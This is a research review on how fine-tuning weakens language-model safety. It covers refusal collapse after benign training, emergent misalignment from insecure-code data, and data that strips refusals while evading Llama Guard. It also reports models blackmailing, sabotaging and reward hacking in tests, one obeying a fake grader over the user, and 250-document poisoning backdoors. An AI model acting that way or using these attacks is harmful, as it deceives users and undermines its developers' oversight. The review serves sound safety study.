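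He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested the idea by ranking harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an average attack success rate of 13%. The rate was 71% with 100 examples chosen because their internal representations were similar to those of harmful data. The chosen examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics.

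The account also predicts that the lowest-ranked examples are safe. They nearly were on Alpaca, with a rate of 3.8% when He and colleagues ranked by gradients. On Dolly, however, their rate was 17.5%, about twice the 8.2% for random examples. The rankings also depended on comparing each example with safe answers as well as harmful ones. Without the safe answers, the supposedly safest Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the supposedly worst.

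*When Safety Routing Breaks* repeated the low-conflict test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. In a version with extra safety training, random examples raised the attack success rate to 83%, while the examples that He and colleagues' method ranked lowest in conflict raised it to 54.2%. The researchers describe the damage as comparable, but the gap is nearly 29 points. With a second ranking method, low-conflict data did more damage than random data in one of three versions of the model. Gradient conflict therefore affects how much safety is lost, but it cannot be the only cause.

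### How to measure the sensitivity of refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that safety training teaches a model to connect its recognition of harm to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this connection, which the researchers call routing. To find where routing is vulnerable, they measure how much small changes in the weights affect refusals.

They start with N harmful prompts xᵢ, each paired with a refusal yᵢ. For each pair they compute the gradient gᵢ of the refusal's log-probability, a list of numbers showing how it would change with each weight. The empirical Fisher matrix averages the product of each gradient with itself:

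F = (1/N) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ, where gᵢ = ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ ; θ)

When the weights move a short distance in direction v, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the refusals' log-probabilities change, where F is the Fisher matrix. Refusals are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. The largest value of vᵀFv over all directions of length one is F's top eigenvalue, λ, which the researchers call sharpness. A full Fisher matrix for 8 billion weights would have 8 billion rows, so the researchers compute a separate one for each block of weights.

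For a small step of length α in the most sensitive direction, the change in the model's refusal behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, is roughly

change ≈ ½ λ α²

If λ is 2, a step of 0.1 produces a change of 0.01. If λ is 11.2 times larger, the same step produces a change of 0.112. A small update can therefore disturb a sharp model.

In Llama 3.1, the sensitivity of refusals was concentrated in a few directions. Among the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block, the top one made up 49.1% of the total for refusals, compared with 27.1% for answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. The gap was smaller in a separate estimate of how many directions mattered, which found 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

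### What 100 harmless examples changed

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as released, and also versions they had safety-trained further on 256 or 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each one on Alpaca, either updating all the weights or training a LoRA adapter. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
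|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The highest figure, 85.7%, comes from a model that complied with no harmful test prompts before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 followed the same pattern, with rates between 63.6% and 72.4% when all its weights were fine-tuned on 100 examples. Safety behaviour learned through preference training was no more durable. A version of Llama 3.1 trained that way went from 0% to 67%.

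LoRA gave much better protection with 100 examples than with 5,000, which is consistent with the view that limiting the update delays the damage. But this experiment doesn't give a developer who trains an adapter on a few hundred examples good reason to expect a result close to 85.7%.

General ability fell much less than safety, and the researchers call the decline mild. But the model that reached 85.7% also dropped from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge. After training on 5,000 examples with all weights changing, it scored 30.6%, where guessing would give 25%. These training runs damaged the model, so part of the safety loss may come from settings that a careful developer would avoid, as *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* argues.

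In the Fisher measurements, further safety training had lowered the sharpness for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but sharpness rose 11.2-fold in a final-layer matrix that writes the layer's result back into the token's representation. By comparison, when a model trained on science questions was then trained on the same Alpaca examples, its final-layer sharpness for science answers rose only 1.2-fold.

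The researchers conclude that benign fine-tuning makes the computation that produces refusals fragile near the output. However, they measured sharpness after refusals had collapsed. High sharpness at that point shows that further updates could easily change the refusals, but not that sharpness caused the collapse.

The sharpness calculation also makes some increase likely once refusals become rare. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The Fisher matrix squares such terms. If a refusal token's probability falls from 99% to 27%, the squared term grows from 0.0001 to about 0.53. Sharpness can therefore rise because the model has stopped refusing, whatever the reason. The science model lost only 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, so its sharpness should rise less. This effect does not explain why the middle layers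 became flatter while the last one sharpened, so the location of the change is better evidence for the routing account than the 11.2-fold increase.

### Refusal can lose without getting weaker

To see what happens between the prompt and the answer, the researchers used a logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. They compared the highest score among refusal tokens with the highest among compliance tokens at the start of the answer.

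In the safety-trained model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so the signal to comply outweighed the signal to refuse.

A small example shows how this can change the answer. Suppose the model is choosing between one refusal token and one compliance token, with scores r and c. The probability of refusing is

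p(refuse) = eʳ / (eʳ + eᶜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − r))

With a refusal score of 5 and a compliance score of 3, the model refuses 88% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the compliance score to 6, the refusal rate falls to 27%, even though the refusal score is still 5. A developer who checked only the refusal score would miss the change. Training on harmless data could plausibly have this effect, since nearly every example in Alpaca teaches the model to start answering.

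The logit lens shows a correlation, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned copy, then replaced one layer's activation in the copy with the original's. If refusal returned, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Patches at deeper layers had a larger effect, and a patch at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original gap between the refusal and compliance scores. Patching from the copy into the original eliminated the original's preference for refusal.

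The 96.9% is less surprising than it sounds because, after the final layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into token scores. Copying that activation therefore copies nearly everything that determines the next token, and would close most of the gap even if the damage had begun much earlier. The weaker effect of earlier patches is more informative because it suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned copy can still turn a healthy activation into compliance. This supports placing much of the switch late in the model.

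### Why a few safety examples restore refusal

If a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, repair should be quick, because the model only needs to reconnect that recognition to a refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Scores on general tests mostly changed little, although one version of Llama 3.1 lost 10.6 percentage points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

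Fast recovery suggests that fine-tuning does not erase everything safety training taught. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides related evidence from models partway through a harmful answer. Even as a model kept writing the answer, its internal signal that the content was harmful became clearer at the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

The researchers also restored some refusals without any training, by starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They take this as a sign that the safety-relevant representations survived, but it is weak evidence. Qi and colleagues got a similar drop from a base model, because text that begins with an apology rarely continues with instructions. Recovery with ten examples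 is stronger evidence, although it could also mean that these models learn to refuse very quickly.

### Updates that bend towards refusal

The routing account describes where safety fails but doesn't explain why training on an unrelated task should affect refusal at all. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical answer. It begins with the argument that if refusal is sensitive to only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can change, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. In a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would have on average about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it would be nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to them.

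But fine-tuning consists of many updates, and each changes the point from which the next begins. An update that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can turn towards them as training continues. Over a short training time t, the total movement of the weights is approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

Here g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and H is the curvature of that loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Although the first term may avoid the sensitive directions completely, the second can still point into them, because moving a weight that matters for the task can change the gradient on one that matters for refusal.

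Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let a be a weight for the task and s a weight for refusal, both starting at zero, with a fine-tuning loss of −a + as. The argument then runs as follows:

1. At the start, the loss changes with a but not with s, so the first update moves only a.
2. Once a has moved, the term as gives the loss a slope in s, so later updates move s as well.
3. After a short time t, a has moved by about t and s by about −½t².
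4. If the damage to refusal is ½λs², it is about λt⁴/8.

When λ is 100, the damage is roughly 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A developer could check refusal early in training, see almost no change, and find a serious drop soon afterwards.

This undermines defences that identify the sensitive directions once and keep updates away from them. Springer and colleagues call the loss "structurally inevitable", but their result does not show that every fine-tune breaks safety. It applies only early in training, and it requires sensitivity concentrated in a few directions, an initial update that nearly avoids them, and enough curvature to bend training towards them. It also assumes that the starting model performs its safety tasks perfectly, though they say weaker conditions suffice.

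Experiments on real models confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. They did not measure the curvature that the argument depends on, because that required too much computation. Instead, they tested an overlap score, which measures how far the completed update lies in the sensitive directions. When all the weights changed, the score was generally higher for training data that damaged safety. However, it failed to identify one damaging set of Alpaca examples, and it did not clearly track harm under LoRA. A high overlap is consistent with the theory, but it could also arise from updates that pointed in those directions from the start. The experiments did not directly test the fourth-power growth.

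Springer and colleagues also state that all fine-tuning made their models more harmful, but their results contain exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

### Gradual drift towards a harmful model

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracks how models' weights change throughout training. The researchers made one copy of each model safer and trained another on harmful answers. The differences in weights between these copies and the original gave a safety direction and a danger direction. The researchers then fine-tuned the original on harmless data with LoRA and measured how far its weights had moved along each direction at every step.

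When researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the model first moved from 0 to about 6 along the danger direction, while its safety score, assigned by another model, fell only from 5 to 4. The model then moved more slowly, but its score dropped below 1. Its position along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. The researchers conclude that a model can tolerate some accumulated drift but loses safety quickly once it leaves a safe region.

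The same movement appeared across three models and two datasets, although Llama 3.1 lost safety more evenly when trained on Alpaca. Larger datasets produced more drift and more damage. Moving the original model directly along the danger direction also made it less safe, which indicates the direction affects behaviour.

The danger direction may still capture more than danger. The researchers created it with supervised training on questions and answers, then used the same kind of training with harmless data. Some of the shared movement could come from the model learning to answer directly or in a dataset's style. The researchers created the safety direction with preference training, so the two directions differ in training method as well as content.

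### Where the accounts conflict

The studies disagree most clearly on whether the choice of data can prevent the loss of safety. The drift researchers scored each Alpaca example by how far it would push the weights towards danger instead of safety. They trained Llama 3.1 on groups of 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking. The attack success rate was 65.8% after training on the riskiest group and 0.4% after training on the least risky. But in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training the same starting model on just 100 low-conflict examples left it with a rate above 50%.

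These experiments differ in that the drift study used LoRA, a different set of harmful prompts and its own ranking method. When it updated all the weights of Qwen3-8B at a tenth of the routing study's learning rate, even the riskiest group gave only 10.7%. The choice of data may matter more when training is gentler. He and colleagues' gradient ranking did poorly in the drift study's comparison. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the group ranked riskiest gave 3.5%, while a group from the middle of the ranking gave 38.7%.

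The accounts also differ on how sharp a safety-trained model is before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility to strong curvature around refusal in the starting model. The routing researchers found that safety training made refusal much flatter, and that sharpness returned only after harmless training. A few directions could dominate in both cases, but under the formula the two accounts share, a small update to such a flat model should do little damage. The damaging runs may have moved the weights too far for an approximation that holds only for small changes. The large drop on MMLU is consistent with this.

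Springer and colleagues predict that movement into the directions to which refusal is most sensitive starts slowly and accelerates. The drift study found rapid early movement towards danger that later slowed. This does not refute the theory, since the danger direction need not match those sensitive directions. But a sudden fall in safety is poor evidence for the curvature mechanism, because gradual drift past a threshold would look much the same in the model's behaviour.

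All these explanations are harder to use if safety has no separate place in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of an update along those directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part along random directions, and it also increased harmfulness more when the training data were harmful. Updates along those directions seemed to have a strong effect whatever the training taught.

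They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but mathematical ability also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. When they compared harmful, useful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

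Wei and colleagues removed a small set of weights that mattered mostly for safety, which seems to contradict this, but they had first excluded weights that also mattered for general ability. When they removed the most important safety component from each weight matrix without that exclusion, average accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. Some weights may serve mainly safety, while others support both safety and general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, so the two could still be separable in a more complicated way.

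Because of this overlap, a developer may be unable to protect the route to refusal without also restricting what the model learns. A direct test would be to hold the final layers fixed during training on harmless data and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, but they chose which weights to freeze by their importance for safety, not by layer, so their result does not settle the question.

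## Narrow training that changes behaviour outside its task

Some models fine-tuned on one narrow task volunteer dangerous advice or deceive users in reply to ordinary questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. A model that has lost its refusals, by contrast, does harm mainly when someone asks it to. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two problems as related but distinct, because in emergent misalignment the bad behaviour spreads to prompts and subjects far outside the training data.

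### The insecure-code experiments

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, later published in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw.

They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was about 5%. The *Nature* version of the paper reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. At a rate of 20%, a tester who asks one question once has about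 an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Training on a control dataset of similar requests with secure code had essentially no such effect, so learning to write code did not cause it. The effect also disappeared with a second control dataset, in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. It apparently mattered that the assistant was harming a user who had not asked for flaws.

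Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. Another copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. A test that counts only refusals could therefore rank the insecure-code model as safer.

In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but almost never without it. The phrase had become a backdoor trigger for this wider misbehaviour, even though the training data contained no examples of it.

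### Learning a character instead of a task

The leading explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would give the training answers. Pretraining on text by and about many kinds of people has made it able to imitate them. An assistant that secretly sabotages a user's code resembles a malicious character more than a helpful one, so training on such answers makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious character outside coding tasks too, including by expressing views about ruling the world.

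A simplified model shows why this might happen. Suppose that the answers mix those of two characters:

p(y | x) = p(helpful) · p(y | x, helpful) + p(malicious) · p(y | x, malicious)

If the malicious character is ten times as likely as the other to insert a flaw into the code, then by Bayes' rule each such example multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by ten. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, two examples bring them to 100 to 99, or about even. When a student asks for insecure code for a class, both characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds hardly change. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it also shifts the model towards whichever character is more likely to give the training answers.

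*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea inside OpenAI's models. The researchers broke the models' activations into simpler features and compared these before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) similarly found in open models that a direction taken from one misaligned model's activations could suppress misalignment in others trained on different data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also attributes the effect to directions that represent character and exist before the narrow training.

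If the effect draws on something already in the model, the starting model should help to predict it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied a good deal between test questions, and that the activations each question produced before fine-tuning could predict the model's alignment score on that question afterwards. Activations from either the instruct model or the earlier base model could predict the score. This shows that structure already in the model matters, but it doesn't establish that the structure is a character.

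Zhang and colleagues also tried to get a model to learn the narrow task without the side effect. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar ways, which may be one reason a change meant for code also affected other subjects.

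### How often the effect appears

Replication results differ on how common emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including LoRA adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in the largest ones. It also reports that Tice and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data in four ways, and that all four versions became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

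Part of the disagreement may come from the standard of proof, since an effect that has to appear with every seed will look rarer than one that has to appear once. The details of the training data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training could produce misalignment, but that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A handful of good examples at first appeared to cure the misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

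That result should make people more cautious about claims of quick repair. The persona-features study reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason to check whether answer length explains that recovery, though it doesn't show that it does.

Some remedies may only hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarises a study by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) of three mitigations used in production. All three lowered the rate of misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in certain contexts. Harmless prompts could trigger it, so a customer might come across it by accident.

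A single safety score after fine-tuning can't show whether the training caused the misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures the change from the starting model across eight kinds of misbehaviour, and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It reports refusals, general ability and the coherence of answers separately, because a damaged model that writes nonsense could otherwise be mistaken for a malicious one. The direct risk to most companies is probably lower than the headline rates, because few would train on data in which every answer sabotages the user.

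### Harmless data that teaches a model to stop refusing

A careful reviewer could reject the insecure-code data because their flaws are visible. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied training data without such flaws. They trained models on harmless requests that the starting model tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. The models learned to stop refusing those requests, and then also complied with harmful requests that never appeared in training.

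The table shows the average harmfulness of answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, as scored by another model. A score of 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help.

| Starting model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data the model tended to refuse | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

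The guard model Llama Guard flagged none of the specially prepared examples and 0.6% of the ordinary ones. A provider that screened uploads by content alone would therefore have judged the more damaging dataset to be slightly safer.

What the model learned affected its behaviour outside the training task only under two conditions. The starting model had to refuse the training requests often enough, and the data had to lack any superficial cue that would let the model fit the answers without changing how it refuses in general. The starting model refused 94% and 91% of the requests in two versions of the data, but training on the version with an easy cue led to an attack success rate of 5%, while training on the version without one led to 69%. Each success rate comes from a single training run, but the gap is too wide for small variations to explain.

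In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the answers and subject matter fixed and varied only how often the model initially refused the requests. As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 88%, harmfulness after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. This supports their view that risk depends on which behaviour the training has to change, as well as on what the data contain.

They also compared the weight changes from their data with those from harmful training, but this comparison gave weaker support. They selected the weights where their data and ordinary data produced the most different updates. On those weights, the updates from their data had a similarity of 0.13 to one harmful run, against 0.04 for ordinary data, and 0.23 to another, against 0.20. These differences are small, and they had chosen weights where the two sets of updates already differed.

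An attacker would need to supply training examples and, for the study's method, measure how likely the starting model is to refuse. Mixing in other data only partly reduced the effect. In a set of 1,000 examples, most of the damage appeared once the prepared examples made up more than 70%, so a few of them in a large upload would probably do much less damage.

A developer could also do something similar by accident. Companies often find that a model refuses reasonable questions, and correcting this means training it to answer requests it used to refuse. The study did not test data collected for that purpose, but such a company would be unwise to check only whether the wrongful refusals have stopped. The Llama-3.1-8B model in the study refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions after training, compared with 3.0% before, so the change did not show in its everyday behaviour.

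### Reinforcement learning and the grader

In reinforcement learning, several strategies can earn the same score from the grader (the program or model that computes the reward). In one case, a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

A language model can similarly learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. While the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward one way of writing a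 loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers a different way. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows the user or the developer instead would have a negative gap, because the other authority always wants the opposite.

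The team applied this to checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority or absorbing the documents faster.

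The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint's honesty changed far more than the early one's depending on whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A good score on such a test may therefore show only that the model can identify what the test rewards.

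Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its tasks had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the cheating less thoroughly changed much less. The method seems to measure what it should, although the trend during training comes from one run of one model.

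Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. For example, if a run has 10,000 training attempts at one kind of task, a habit that suits that task can be rewarded in all of them. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind can be rewarded in just 100 attempts, but working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000.

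In a toy model from the forum post *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also comes to dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough, even when it is rare at the start. If the same holds for real models, the variety that developers add to help a model cope with new situations could also strengthen reward-seeking.

A related side effect is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at the task. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that this behaviour could spread to deception, sabotage of research and cyberattacks. It also warns that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A company that uses reinforcement learning to make a coding agent pass more tests therefore has a security reason to check how the agent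 passes them.

### Good behaviour also spreads, but unevenly

If training can spread bad behaviour beyond its task, it might spread good behaviour too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Anthropic's older Claude models. Some of these models had resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The paper attributes this mainly to earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't show the models how to behave when using tools.

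The first remedy was to train the model on scenarios like the tests. About 10,000 examples of the model declining the unethical option reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of training text reduced it to about 1%.

The same improvement took about a twenty-eighth as much text when the model instead learned to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. These conversations looked much less like the tests, since the person, not the AI, had to decide what to do. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered, since the misalignment rate was 19% without a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

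Training on documents about those principles, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. This approach draws on the persona explanation, since the stories were meant to change the model's expectations of how an AI character behaves. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories were necessary.

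The more obvious remedy is to train the model on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received the training. A downstream developer who finds a failure and fine-tunes on more examples of it may likewise improve the test result but change little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

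Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training carried over better to their tests. This is in some tension with the Apollo framework, which implies that variety also favours reward-seeking. Both can be true if variety strengthens whatever general strategy the rewards support. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

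In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations. They reported that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

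A model's earlier training also affects how far good behaviour learned in fine-tuning generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles they should follow, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. A company that reuses its fine-tuning data on a new starting model therefore can't assume that the data will have the same effect.

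Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious despite the encouraging results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes the methods that worked best on particular tests, whereas Lindsey describes a wider range of attempts. A developer with less data and fewer tests than Anthropic should probably expect results closer to those Lindsey describes.

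### Harm with and without an attacker

Some of these changes let an outsider exploit a model, and others make it unreliable even when nobody is attacking it. The models in *Safety Offset Learning* belong mainly to the first group, because they answered harmless questions normally and the danger arises when somebody makes a harmful request. Adversarial prompts are therefore a suitable test, and the attack success rate is a reasonable measure.

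The insecure-code model is unreliable even when nobody is attacking it. A customer who asks for an ordinary script may get one with a hidden flaw, and a customer who asks for advice may get dangerous advice. Testing with adversarial prompts can miss this, so a developer also has to check the model's responses to ordinary requests, repeatedly and on subjects outside the training data. An attacker may later exploit flaws in the software the model wrote. In the version with a trigger phrase, anyone who knows the phrase can cause the misbehaviour deliberately.

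Reward-seeking can make a model unreliable and open it to attack. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata, which described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4. An attacker might exploit this behaviour by describing a fake grader in a prompt injection. The checkpoint had no safety training, so a finished product might ignore such metadata.

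## Weaknesses planted through data, models and adapters

An attacker can remove a model's safeguards or plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. Removing safeguards is usually easier. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains in a policy brief that fine-tuning in 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues removed guardrails and exposed behaviour the model already had. But a backdoor requires the model to learn something new and retain it through any later training.

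| Access | What the attacker must control | What can persist | What commonly defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the text that someone else trains on | A learned link between trigger and behaviour | Data review, or enough later training on clean data |
| Weights | The model file before the developer downloads it | Altered weights, sometimes even after further fine-tuning | Later clean training, or a model on which the method fails |
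| Shared adapter | A file that other people choose to attach | The bad behaviour, while the adapter is attached or merged | Detaching an adapter that nobody has merged |
| Hosted service | The training file in the attacker's own account | An altered private model, while the provider runs it | Data screening, tests after training and output filters |

Researchers have mostly measured these attacks on their own models, so the success rates show what the attacks can achieve and how much they require, but not how often attackers have tampered with models or adapters on public hubs.

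### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need access to the model. The poisoned data may be a web page that ends up in a pretraining dataset, or an example that a company gets from a contractor. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset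 at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was meant to write when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

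For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If success had depended on the percentage, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

The team then planted a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when the trigger followed the request. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests.

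A percentage limit on suspicious data may therefore protect a developer poorly. A limit of 0.1% allows one bad example in a dataset of 1,000, but 100 in a dataset of 100,000.

The figure of 250 documents comes from a narrow experiment. Anthropic describes it as using "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. They planted another harmless backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, and then continued training on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

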